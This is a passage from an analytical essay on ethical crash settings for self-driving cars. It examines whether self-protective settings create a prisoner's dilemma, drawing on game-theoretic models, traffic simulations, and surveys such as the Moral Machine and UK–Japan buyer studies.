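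If every car minimises harm, a person dies only when her own car sacrifices her, so her yearly risk is d. If every car is self-protective, her car never sacrifices her, but each car kills two other people at rate d, so her yearly risk is 2d. The table gives her risk for each choice she could make.

| What the other cars do | Her car minimises harm | Her car protects her |
|---|---|---|
| All minimise harm | 1d | 0 |
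| Half minimise harm, half protect their occupants | 2d | 1d |
| All protect their occupants | 3d | 2d |

Choosing self-protection lowers her own risk by 1d, whatever the others do. It also adds a total of 2d to other people's risk, but she doesn't bear any of that. If everyone reasons this way, each person faces a risk of 2d instead of 1d.

Selfish owners gain only while they are a minority. Once half the cars are self-protective, their owners face 1d, the same as if nobody were selfish. An owner whose car still minimises harm then faces 2d, the same as if everyone were selfish, so she might understandably give up on minimising harm.

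The argument holds only if cars that put their passengers first cause more harm in total than they prevent. *자율주행자동차의 윤리 선택에 따른 교통사고비용 분석* (2018), a Korean analysis of accident costs, offers some support. It considered crashes that self-driving cars could not avoid because of an unexpected sinkhole. Costs were highest when cars put their passengers first and lowest when they minimised harm to people. Oddly, a third rule, designed to minimise accident costs, did not produce the lowest costs, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

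The figure of 1d also assumes that harm-minimising cars don't get in each other's way, although the two identical ones did in the four-pedestrian case. A common rule has its full benefit only if the cars can also coordinate.

### People who never ride in the cars

So far, we have assumed that everyone who might die in a crash also has a self-driving car. In reality, self-protective cars would also kill some pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers who never ride in a self-driving car. If these people make up a share q of the deaths and all the cars are self-protective, the risk to each rider is 2(1 − q)d.

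| Share of victims who never ride (q) | Rider's risk if all cars minimise harm | Rider's risk if all cars are self-protective | Non-riders killed per crash if all cars are self-protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1d | 2d | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1d | 1.5d | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1d | 1d | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1d | 0.5d | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1d | 0 | 2 |

When q reaches one half, riders as a group no longer lose if they all choose self-protective cars, and above one half they gain. The prisoner's dilemma among riders then disappears, because the setting that is best for each rider is also best for riders as a group. Self-protective cars still kill two people for every one they save, but at least half of the dead are people who had no setting to choose.

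This changes the case for a law. Below one half, riders could accept harm minimisation for their own sake, as a bargain with one another. Above it, a law would have to make them accept more risk to protect other people. Protecting others may well be a better reason for a law, but Gogoll and Müller give a different one, which was meant to persuade selfish people.

If a self-protective car would kill k people for each occupant it saves, riders as a group lose only when q is below 1 − 1/k. With five victims per occupant saved, this threshold is 80%.

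The share q would probably be highest when self-driving cars are new. If one road user in ten rides in them and the victims are a cross-section of road users, q is 0.9. Self-protective cars would then leave riders as a group worse off only if they killed more than ten people for each occupant they saved. The argument from self-interest is therefore weakest when governments are likely to first write the rules, and it becomes stronger as more people ride, even occasionally. A woman who takes a driverless taxi to work and walks home counts as a rider, because other people's self-protective cars endanger her on the walk.

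### Riders who know their position

Hübner and White compare the equal-chance calculation with one by the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined choosing how a society of N people should distribute its resources. If you have a 1/N chance of being each person, your expected welfare is the average welfare, so you should choose the distribution with the highest average. Harsanyi used the equal chance as a moral constraint to make the choice fair, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat it as a factual claim about traffic, and that claim is often false.

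In the earlier example of three people in two cars, selfish settings kill a person in half of such crashes, whether they travel alone or with a companion. Under harm minimisation, someone who always travels alone dies in every such crash, and someone who always travels with a companion never does. A commuter who drives alone therefore has a selfish reason to oppose harm minimisation as a common rule, and a reason to carry a passenger if it is adopted.

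Some people also ride in cars more than others. Suppose that the risk from a person's own car rises in proportion to how much she rides, while other people's cars endanger everyone equally. Someone who rides three times as much as average then faces a risk of 3d if all cars minimise harm and 2d if all cars protect their own occupants, so she prefers the second policy. Someone who rides a fifth as much as average faces 0.2d under the first policy and 2d under the second, so she prefers the first. If the danger from other cars also rises in proportion to riding, the heavy user faces 3d and 6d, and she too is safer if all cars minimise harm.

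Harm minimisation can therefore save lives overall without being in everyone's interest. An occupant who knows she would lose from it could still accept it as fair, but only for a moral reason.

### Settings that others can see or punish

A lone self-protective owner faces no risk in the first table because the harm-minimising cars sacrifice their occupants for her as they would for anyone else. If those cars could detect her setting, they might sacrifice their occupants only for people in other harm-minimising cars. Her risk would then rise from 0 to 2d, while everyone else's would stay at about 1d.

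The result holds for any mixture. If a share s of the cars is self-protective, their owners face 2d and the others face (1 + s)d, assuming that the two people at risk in each crash have the same setting. Nobody would then gain by being selfish, so there would be no prisoner's dilemma.

Until the selfish owners switched settings, this solution would sometimes require harm-minimising cars to kill two people to save one, and the victims might be children or taxi passengers who never chose the setting. It would also require proof of each car's setting, since the owner of a self-protective car would benefit from broadcasting a false one.

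Penalties could work with fewer deaths. In the illustration, an owner gains only 1d from a selfish setting. If d is one in a million per year and she would pay $10 to avoid that much risk, an insurance surcharge of $11 a year would be enough to change her mind. Contissa and colleagues expect surcharges of this kind. Carmakers also face social pressure, as the outcry over Mercedes showed.

Some owners may not need a penalty to choose harm minimisation. Anyone who gives each stranger's life more than half the weight of her own would choose it in this illustration, whatever other people did. The moral owners in Gogoll and Müller's third step, however, will cooperate only if others do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but nobody wants to cooperate alone. These owners need reliable assurance about what others will do, and a law is only one way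 to provide it. The number of owners of each kind is uncertain, although Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of harm-minimising cars for others but preferred to ride in self-protective ones.

Even where the prisoner's dilemma is real, cars may not all need the same setting. Nyholm suggests common limits within which some people could be more altruistic than others. On the ethical knob, the car in the illustration sacrifices its occupant as long as her weight is below two thirds, so capping that weight just under two thirds would have the same effect as a uniform rule. A strict limit also has a drawback that is missing from the argument. According to *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which models the regulator's choice, harm-minimising rules make people less willing to adopt cars that have fewer accidents in the first place.

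### The survival lottery

Hübner and White's main objection is that the equal-chance calculation would also justify the "survival lottery", a practice nearly everyone rejects. In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris, whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person and use the organs to save the patients. With two patients and one donor, the lottery reduces the deaths from two to one, so the risk of dying for someone equally likely to be any of the three falls from two in three to one in three. If self-interest under ignorance justifies harm-minimising cars, it should also justify the lottery.

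Hübner and White conclude that a crash rule must also distinguish people who are already involved in the danger from those who are not. They offer two definitions of being uninvolved. Under the first, a person is uninvolved if she would be unharmed unless the car acted, which may rule out swerving into an occupied lane as well as onto a pavement. Under the second, she is uninvolved if she has not accepted the risks of traffic and can reasonably expect to be safe where she is, like a customer in a roadside café. The car should still minimise harm among people who are involved.

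In a footnote, Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians. Hübner and White reply that Gogoll and Müller's method has no principled way to exclude bystanders, since anyone might be one.

The objection is a convincing criticism of how Gogoll and Müller arrive at their rule. It weakens the prisoner's dilemma argument less, because selfish settings could leave people worse off even if the best common rule protects bystanders. Such protection would strengthen the argument. If the law forbade every car to hit people outside traffic, fewer victims would be people who never ride, and a larger share of the remaining crashes would be between riders, where selfishness does leave all riders worse off.

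Bracanović uses the lottery to argue that a public policy of sacrificing some people for others can cause widespread fear, which a utilitarian would have to count as well as the deaths. A mandatory ethics setting would probably frighten people less than the lottery, because a car would rarely have to apply it.

### Is traffic usually a prisoner's dilemma?

A selfish car's best choice can depend on what the other cars do. *Decision Making via Game Theory for Autonomous Vehicles* (Vicini, Albut and colleagues, 2022) analyses two self-driving cars travelling side by side when a deer appears in front of the left one. The left car can hit the deer or swerve right. The right car can stay where it is or leave the road to make room. Each car cares only about its own outcome. In one version, driving on is worth 0, leaving the road −1, hitting the deer −2 and colliding with the other car −3.

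Vicini and colleagues treat the game as a version of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both want to avoid a collision. It has two stable outcomes in which neither car chooses at random: both cars swerve, or both stay in their lanes. The left car prefers that both swerve, while the right car prefers that both stay. A selfish right car will leave the road if it expects the left car to swerve.

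Here the danger is that one car wrongly predicts what the other will do. If the left car swerves and the right one stays, they collide. In a third stable result, each car swerves one time in three, and they collide in two encounters out of nine. For two harm-minimising cars, the better result is the one in which both swerve, since its total harm is 1 instead of 2. A common rule could therefore still help, but by letting each car predict the other's action, not by removing a temptation.

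*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) looked for social dilemmas in recordings of real lane changes. It classified each vehicle's behaviour as cooperative or not, estimated the vehicles' payoffs for each combination of behaviours, and checked whether those payoffs formed a dilemma. About 4% of the situations were dilemmas for the car changing lanes and 11% for the car that would have to make room. Most of these were stag hunts or prisoner's dilemmas, and games of chicken were rare.

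On this evidence, individual and common interests conflict in only a small part of ordinary driving. But the study covered only successful lane changes, so it left out attempts that failed because the other car did not yield, which is where selfish driving would probably do the most damage.

### Pedestrians who respond to the mixture

In Gogoll and Müller's model, car owners respond to one another, but the people outside the cars don't respond. Yoo and Slavkovik's *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction* models a pedestrian who decides whether to cross illegally in front of an approaching self-driving car. The model first appeared in Yoo's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from an Economics Perspective*.

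The pedestrian knows that some cars give priority to people outside and others to their occupants, but not which type is coming. Their encounter is therefore a Bayesian game, in which a player must act on probabilities about whom she faces. The pedestrian and the car choose at the same time whether to go or stop. Her payoff is c if she crosses and the car stops, e if she waits, and a if both go and she risks a collision, where c > e > a.

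Both types of car rank driving on while the pedestrian waits as the best outcome. The outsider-protecting car ranks a collision last, so it stops if she crosses, whereas the occupant-protecting car ranks stopping last and so always drives on. In Yoo and Slavkovik's example, a collision carries a penalty of 0.1 for either type, while stopping carries no penalty for the outsider-protecting car and a penalty of 0.2 for the occupant-protecting car.

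If a share p of the cars protects outsiders, the pedestrian's expected payoff from crossing is pc + (1 − p)a. Crossing is worthwhile when this is at least e, which gives the threshold:

p ≥ (e − a) ÷ (c − a)

Below the threshold, the only stable result is that the pedestrian waits and every car drives on. At or above it, that result is still stable, but so is another, in which she crosses, the cars that protect outsiders stop and the others don't. Yoo and Slavkovik think local norms and expectations may determine which result people settle into.

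Suppose waiting is worth 0, a successful crossing is worth 1 and a collision is worth −99. Crossing is then worthwhile only if more than 99% of cars protect outsiders, so pedestrians would wait if even 2% of cars protected their occupants first. If every car always stopped, pedestrians could step out whenever they liked. Yoo and Slavkovik, following the researcher Millard-Ball, call this "pedestrian supremacy". They suggest keeping the share of outsider-protecting cars close to, but below, 100%, so that the remaining cars discourage people from stepping out.

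In this model, occupant-protecting cars benefit riders in harm-minimising cars, whereas a defector in the prisoner's dilemma harms the other player. Pedestrians can't tell the two types of car apart, so they wait for both, and harm-minimising cars get a clear road without threatening anyone. Pedestrians wait longer as a result, and some may be hit. In the outcome where pedestrians cross, they step in front of an occupant-protecting car with probability 1 − p, where p is the share of harm-minimising cars. If that share is 99%, this happens in one crossing in a hundred. Even where most pedestrians wait, children and people who misjudge the mix of cars would be at risk.

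Yoo and Slavkovik also hope that makers will advertise their cars' principles. That would undermine the deterrent they describe, which relies on pedestrians' uncertainty. Pedestrians who could recognise a car's make and knew its principle could step out only in front of cars that would stop.

A bigger problem is that the model treats impatience as self-protection. Yoo and Slavkovik say that it covers dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable, and that an occupant-protecting car would yield at marked crossings in normal traffic. But in the payoffs, the car can always prevent the collision by stopping. Stopping seldom puts its passengers in serious danger, so a car that risks hitting someone to avoid waiting is seldom doing so to protect them. The model is therefore more informative about how assertively a car should drive than about whom it should protect in a crash.

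The threshold also depends on what pedestrians believe about the risk. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) estimated from people's behaviour that they placed a relatively small value on avoiding a crash with a self-driving vehicle. The paper suggests that participants may have trusted the safety operator on board to step in. People who similarly trust a car's brakes might cross even when the true share of outsider-protecting cars is below the threshold.

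### Selfish and altruistic cars at a junction

Simulations can test whether mixing selfish and considerate cars slows traffic or makes it more dangerous. Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, simulated four cars arriving from four directions at a junction without traffic lights. Every tenth of a second, each car chose its acceleration by predicting how the others would respond, based on its belief about which car had priority.

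A lawful car followed the Japanese right-of-way rules. A selfish car always gave itself priority, though it still took account of what the others would do. An intermediate car began by claiming priority but gave way if the situation required it, and an irrational car accelerated and braked at random. These were the results when all four cars started from a standstill:

| Cars at the junction | Average time | Runs with congestion | Runs with a collision |
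|---|---|---|---|
| Four lawful | 5.69 s | 0% | 0% |
| Three lawful, one selfish | 5.40 s | 0.2% | 0% |
| Four intermediate | 5.91 s | 0% | 0% |
| Three intermediate, one irrational | 9.19 s | 4.0% | 0.4% |

One selfish car cut the average time by about 5%. Pruekprasert and colleagues suggest that a selfish car makes the decision easier because the others must let it through, leaving only three cars to work out their order. Similarly, in the four-pedestrian case, the self-protective car's refusal to turn right determined what the other car should do.

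The details of the right-of-way rules support this explanation. Cars normally give way to a car on their left, but when four cars arrive from four directions, each has another on its left, so the rule doesn't determine which goes first. Unless one is clearly closer to the centre, the lawful cars in the simulation each pick an order at random, so they may disagree about whose turn it is. The selfish car settles part of that disagreement. A better tie-breaking rule could do the same without rewarding selfish driving.

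More selfishness would not necessarily make the cars faster. Pruekprasert and colleagues didn't simulate two or more fully selfish cars, and the four intermediate cars, which all began by claiming priority, were slower than the four lawful ones. We also can't tell from the averages who gained. The selfish car may have saved more time than the average while the others waited longer.

In another set of runs, the cars could already be moving when they approached. One selfish car among three lawful ones again reduced the average time, from 5.54 to 5.06 seconds, and increased congestion from 0.5% to 1.4%. But the selfish car could start at up to 60 km/h and the lawful ones at no more than about 22 km/h, so part of the saving may come from its higher starting speed.

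The absence of collisions is even less informative, because the simulation gives each car an enormous penalty, a number with 300 zeros, for coming within half a metre of another whose path might cross its own. The selfish car therefore claims priority, as a pushy driver would, but tries as hard as any other car to avoid hitting someone, so it does not closely resemble a car that would kill two strangers to save its occupant.

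### Selfish and altruistic cars at a motorway merge

Altruism had a much larger effect in a simulation of a human-driven car joining a busy motorway. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic*, trained self-driving cars by trial and error, rewarding them according to this formula:

Reward = cos φ × own performance + sin φ × other vehicles' performance, added up

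Performance includes distance travelled and smooth driving. The angle φ determines how much weight the car gives to other vehicles. At 0°, it gives them none. At 45°, it gives every vehicle nearby the same weight as itself, so the cars that Toghi and colleagues call altruistic are closer to impartial. All the human drivers in the simulation were selfish.

After 30,000 training runs, the team compared selfish and altruistic self-driving cars in 3,000 test runs. With selfish cars, the merging car usually crashed after about 220 metres or got stuck on the ramp. With altruistic ones, it generally joined safely and travelled about 450 metres. There were also far fewer collisions, and vehicles overall travelled further on average.

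The altruistic cars learned several ways to make room for a merging car. One slowed down to hold back the traffic behind it and open a gap, and another moved into a free lane. A third changed lanes to let the merging car in, then changed again to speed up, so helping did not always delay it much.

This is good evidence that considerate driving can prevent dangerous situations, at least in simulation. We can learn little from it about the temptation to be selfish, because the self-driving cars in each comparison were either all selfish or all altruistic. A test of the prisoner's dilemma would put one selfish self-driving car among altruistic ones and measure whether it did better than the others. Toghi and colleagues also used a simple model of human drivers, and real drivers might respond differently to a car that made room for them.

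More recent work extends the question to larger flows of traffic. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses similar weights to study queues at a bottleneck, where both self-driving cars and human drivers vary in how selfish they are. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) studies how altruistic self-driving cars and self-interested human drivers spread out over a road network.

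Results about delays don't directly apply to unavoidable crashes. A car that yields at a junction loses a second or two, and another car may yield to it later, but an occupant whose car sacrifices her gets no such benefit in return. The cars in these simulations also never had to choose whom to injure. To find out whether a mixed fleet leaves people worse off in crashes, researchers would have to vary the share of self-protective cars, simulate situations with no safe manoeuvre, and count injuries separately for riders and for people who never ride.

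## Which principles do people want, for themselves and for others?

Owners who can choose their car's ethical setting face a prisoner's dilemma only if enough of them want cars that put their own passengers first. Hardly anyone has had that choice, so the evidence comes from surveys. People say what they think a car should do and which car they would buy, and the two answers often differ.

### Six surveys from 2015

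For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. They discarded the answers of anyone who failed a simple attention check, typically about 10% of the sample.

| Study | People | What they considered | Result |
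|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | Sacrificing a passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when this saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car in which a relative would ride with them | Median likelihood of buying: 50 out of 100 if self-protective, 19 if harm-minimising |
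| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points between crash rules | A rule that kills the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | A law requiring the sacrifice | Average agreement stayed below 50 out of 100, even when a car would save ten people |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car if the government required harm minimisation | Median likelihood of buying: 59 without the regulation, 21 with it |

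People approved of harm-minimising cars and were happy for others to have them, but were reluctant to buy one. In Study 3, they still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral when a relative was in the car, but they preferred the car that would spare both them and the relative. They weren't keen on the self-protective car either, giving it a median rating of only 50. We can't tell from these medians how many people would choose each setting, or therefore how mixed a fleet would be.

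The low figures for a mandatory ethics setting may have little to do with the government's role and instead reflect buyers' dislike of the setting itself. The harm-minimising car scored 19 in Study 3, which mentioned no law, and 21 in Study 6, which did. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions differed.

Later surveys found similar gaps. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles*, a 2025 review, reports that Joo and Kim (2023) found a "striking mismatch" between what people wanted for society and what they wanted for themselves. According to *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025), the 460 people Sui surveyed in 2023 wanted to protect themselves when they imagined being occupants and to minimise harm when only pedestrians were at risk. They preferred "hybrid" cars that treated the two cases differently.

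### Choosing a setting in the UK and Japan

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in the UK in spring 2021 and 346 in Japan the following winter. They asked which of four car settings people would buy: save the most people, save the car's occupants, save pedestrians, or choose at random between occupants and pedestrians.

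| Setting people would buy | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Save the occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Save the pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |

If everyone bought the car they preferred and cars met at random, the two cars would have different settings in about 68% of encounters in the UK and 59% in Japan. But fewer than a quarter of people in either country chose to put occupants first, so most owners would not start with a selfish setting.

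People's choices changed when they thought about their families. When they imagined a young relative who often rode in the car, the share choosing to save the occupants rose to 57% in the UK and 40% in Japan. When they imagined a young relative who was often on foot, the share choosing to save pedestrians rose to 50% in the UK and 74% in Japan. A parent whose child both rides and walks might have no stable preference.

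The gap between what people thought was right and what they would buy was also smaller in the UK than in the American surveys. In the UK, 55% thought all cars should save the most people, and 46% would buy such a car for themselves. The difference may come from the wording, because Bonnefon and colleagues asked people in Study 3 to imagine themselves and a relative dying.

Takaguchi and colleagues also had people choose between cars with different settings and prices. Compared with a car set to save the most people, UK respondents on average valued one set to save pedestrians £10,700 less and one set to save occupants £3,170 less. Respondents in Japan on average valued the pedestrian setting £4,180 more and the occupant setting £6,470 less. The £10,700 figure is an extrapolation, because prices in the experiment differed by at most £8,000.

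### Could a mandate cost lives?

Study 6 led Bonnefon and colleagues to worry that a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise harm could put off so many buyers that it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Takaguchi and colleagues call this the "utility paradox". The same concern underlies the utilitarian defence of self-protective cars.

In the paper's own survey, people seemed less willing to buy a driverless car if its ethical setting was mandated. Before hearing anything about settings, 74% of UK respondents and 82% of Japanese respondents said they were likely to buy one. If every car had to save its occupants, 47% of UK respondents would buy one. If every car had to save pedestrians, 60% of Japanese respondents would. According to the paper's discussion, any mandated setting cut the number of willing UK buyers by 20%, but a drop from 74% to 47% is 27 percentage points, or more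 than a third of those buyers. Saving the most people was about as popular in the UK as saving the occupants, so mandating it would not have kept many more buyers.

A rough calculation shows how such a fall could increase deaths. Suppose that, over the same amount of traffic, human drivers would cause 100 deaths and self-driving cars would cause 10. If 74% of the cars are self-driving, 26 + 7.4 = 33.4 people die. If only 47% are, human drivers alone cause 53 deaths, so the mandate would increase total deaths even if it prevented every death caused by self-driving cars.

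A much smaller fall would be enough. If the setting matters in 1% of the deaths that self-driving cars cause, and harm minimisation prevents half of those, it saves 0.05 lives for every 90 that the switch from human driving saves. The mandate would then do net harm if it deterred more than about one buyer in 1,800.

But if the setting matters so rarely, buyers have little reason to care about it. A survey that describes a fatal crash asks people to imagine something they will probably never face, and buyers who knew the odds might ignore the setting. Bonnefon and colleagues expect buyers to care, because such crashes are so upsetting that they will get far more attention than their frequency warrants. The outcry over Mercedes suggests they may be right about the attention, but it doesn't show what people would buy.

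The UK and Japanese figures also have a weakness as evidence for a personal ethics setting. People answered the first question before learning that a car might have to choose who dies. Some of the later fall could be a reaction to learning this, and people would learn the same thing from a menu of settings. Takaguchi and colleagues did not ask how likely people were to buy a car if they could choose its setting.

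The nearest substitute is the share of respondents who would buy a self-driving car under at least one of the three mandates, which was 77% in the UK and 79% in Japan. But respondents answered each question on the assumption that all other cars would have the same setting. Someone who would buy a pedestrian-saving car if every car saved pedestrians might refuse if her neighbours could buy cars that put their occupants first, so the survey doesn't measure demand when cars have different settings.

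The adoption argument also holds only if people who refuse to buy a self-driving car keep driving, but some might take a driverless taxi instead, without checking which ethical principle it follows. The reluctance must also last long enough to outweigh the law's benefits, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that their results reflected opinion at the start of a public debate. A government could offset some of the reluctance with a subsidy. Takaguchi and colleagues estimate that about £4,000 might shift Japanese buyers towards cars that save the most people. They also suggest allowing a choice at first and imposing a common setting once most human-driven cars are gone.

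The argument is a good reason to measure demand before passing a law, but a weaker reason to reject a mandate permanently, because it rests on what people said about a product they had never used.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of opinions comes from the Moral Machine, an online game that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

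Players saw crashes in sessions of 13. In each one, a car with no safe option could stay on course or swerve, and the player clicked on the outcome they preferred. One group of one to five characters would die and another would live. The characters included babies, doctors, criminals and pets. The game varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- passengers or pedestrians
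- staying on course or swerving
- crossing legally or illegally
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status

Because the game varied these factors together, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of survival. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's, so players spared the young about three times in four.

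Players of the Moral Machine only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers, the choice that matters most for self-protective cars. They also judged what "the self-driving car" should do, without saying which car they would buy. The Moral Machine therefore tells us less about a fleet of cars that people choose freely than the much smaller survey in the UK and Japan does.

It is more useful on differences between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

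| Cluster | Examples | How its preferences stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | More weight on sparing the young than in the Eastern cluster |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Less weight on sparing the young or people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France | More weight on sparing the young, women and the fit, and less on sparing humans over pets |

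People in individualistic cultures cared more about saving the greater number. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. These preferences differ mostly in strength, so cars built to match each country's answers would often act the same way. But a small change in the weight given to a preference can reverse what a car does in a given crash, as with the ethical knob.

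Awad and colleagues report that the preference for pedestrians in the Moral Machine was about equally weak in all three clusters. This conflicts with Takaguchi and colleagues' claim that their Japanese results fit the Moral Machine because the preference was stronger in its Eastern cluster. The evidence that Japanese buyers favour pedestrians so strongly therefore comes only from the survey's 346 respondents. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this strong preference, including public concern in Japan about elderly drivers hitting pedestrians.

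The Moral Machine's players volunteered, so they may not represent their countries. They also had to favour one group or the other. In a 2020 study, Bigman and Gray let people choose to treat both groups equally. Hölzer (2025) reports in a book review, *Enter Technico*, that this option cut the share who favoured high-status people from 79.7% to 12.7%.

Accounts of the same study conflict on whether people still wanted to save the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair write that 81.6% did and 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks Paulo and Kirchmair swapped the two figures. Takaguchi and colleagues put the share who preferred equal treatment at about 40%. Saving more lives looks like the most popular principle when people must pick a side, but its popularity is much less certain when they can decline to pick one.

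### Does the way of asking change the answer?

Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, argue that many experiments have little real-world validity. They recommend simulators and virtual reality, so that people feel more involved in their choices. In survey questions, as in trolley cases, it is also usually certain who will die. Takaguchi and colleagues report that in a 2017 driving-simulator experiment by Wintersberger and colleagues, the 40 participants were more willing to make altruistic choices when their own odds of survival were better.

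*Goodness behind a wheel*, published in September 2026, tested how the format of a scenario affects judgements about ordinary traffic. In the first of its two experiments, 457 professional ethicists rated human drivers in minor incidents from 1 to 10. One driver, for example, was taking a child to school and came to a yellow light. About half the ethicists read the story, and the others watched it as a computer-generated video.

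| Average rating | Read the story | Watched the video |
|---|---|---|
| Driver obeyed the rule | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| Driver broke the rule | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| No collision | 5.47 | 4.18 |
| Minor collision | 3.50 | 4.05 |

In the second experiment, 146 students watched scenes on a 360-degree screen. These viewers rated drivers who obeyed the rules higher than rule-breakers, while readers did the reverse. Whether there was a collision affected readers' ratings a good deal but hardly changed viewers' ratings. The driver's character, such as whether a parent was caring or abusive, affected ratings in both groups and had the largest effect in the second experiment.

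The stories involved no deaths and no self-driving cars, so the results don't show which crash setting people want. Format may also matter less in fatal dilemmas, since the paper cites an earlier experiment that found no significant difference between choices made in text, video and virtual reality. Still, if the same story can produce opposite judgements in two formats, a designer should hesitate to turn one survey's answers into weights for a car.

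### What the people who build the cars think

If makers choose the settings, their engineers' opinions may matter more than buyers'. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing self-driving cars and three of whom worked for regulators. The researchers described two crashes. In one, a car had to hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder fell in front of a car. If the car stayed on course, the crash would kill its occupant, and if it mounted the pavement to avoid the boulder, a pedestrian there would die instead. The researchers then varied the details to see what would change each expert's mind.

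Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake. Ten put great weight on the rules of the road, and ten on who was responsible for the risk. Some of those who stressed responsibility argued that an occupant, unlike a pedestrian on the pavement, had accepted the danger of travelling by car. Five cared whether the potential victims were good people. Only three insisted on protecting the occupant whatever the details, and six avoided the question.

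The groups overlapped, and the follow-up questions differed from expert to expert, so the counts don't measure how common each view is in the industry. But they do show that leaving the choice to makers would not guarantee that all cars follow the same principles. A companion paper, *‘That’s just weird’* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025), reports that experts thought humans would ultimately be responsible for how the cars behaved in collisions.

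In the interviews, experts also gave reasons that a survey would miss. Some would steer away from a group because more people might die, and others because a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's. Both would give the same answer in a survey, but they might disagree if the car's predictions improved.

### How much should these answers count?

Nyholm gives three reasons for not using such surveys as premises in an argument about what cars should do. One is that most people have little experience of self-driving cars and will probably change their minds when they have more. This seems right, and it applies to all the large surveys above. They date from 2015 to early 2022, when hardly any respondents could have ridden in a driverless car. Awad and colleagues add that opinions may change once people can name the victims.

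Another reason is that people can state a preference in a survey without having to justify it. The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* similarly objects that adding up clicks can't replace the participation and debate through which a democracy should settle moral disagreement. A survey could still be a useful start to that debate, and Awad and colleagues hope theirs will prompt governments to consult the public.

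Nyholm's remaining reason is that people's attitudes look inconsistent. Nobody could plausibly argue that everyone else should have a harm-minimising car while we have cars that save us. That is a fair objection to using the preference as a moral principle. But people need not be confused to have this preference, just as someone can support a tax and wish to pay less of it without being confused. We would expect the preference from people in a prisoner's dilemma, and a regulator can use it to predict what they may do if free to choose.

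The main reply to Nyholm is that a policy has to work among people as they are. Awad and colleagues agree that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy, but they point out that people's willingness to buy self-driving cars and tolerate them on the roads depends on how palatable the rules are. In a laboratory study, *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, 34 participants also found a machine's decision in a crash more acceptable when it matched their own. Since people disagree about these decisions, no single setting could match everyone's choice.

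Paulo and Kirchmair give public opinion a larger role. According to Hölzer, they hold that a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and serious moral theories, once researchers have filtered out biased preferences. Hölzer welcomes the idea but objects that it leaves unclear how to balance preferences and theories. He also wants researchers to ask about choices that cars can make, since current systems can't reliably detect a person's age or social status, and sometimes can't count the people in front of them.

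Public opinion about age can constrain a policy without deciding it. The Moral Machine's players strongly preferred to spare the young, but the German ethics commission ruled out distinctions by age. Awad and colleagues don't conclude that the commission was wrong, but they say a government that gives children no special status must explain why and prepare for a backlash when a car kills a child.

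Choosing principles by whether people accept them also gives buyers more influence than pedestrians. Buyers who dislike a setting can refuse the car, and according to the adoption argument, each refusal leads to more deaths. Pedestrians can complain or vote, but they can't choose whether they encounter the car. A policy designed only to maximise sales would therefore favour potential buyers over the people the car might hit.

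## Is it fair that people in some cars carry more of the risk?

A mixed fleet affects who dies in crashes as well as how many. In the earlier illustration, each car, at some low yearly rate d, must either sacrifice its one occupant or kill two other people. Suppose half of those other people never ride in a self-driving car.

| Share of cars that are self-protective | Yearly risk in a self-protective car | Yearly risk in a harm-minimising car | Non-riders killed per 100 such crashes |
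|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1d | 0 |
| Half | 0.5d | 1.5d | 50 |
| All | 1d | – | 100 |

As in the four-pedestrian case, people in the less selfish cars bear the extra risk. Owners of harm-minimising cars may at least have chosen this risk. Non-riders gain nothing from other people's selfish settings, yet they suffer half the deaths those settings cause.

### People who can't afford a self-driving car

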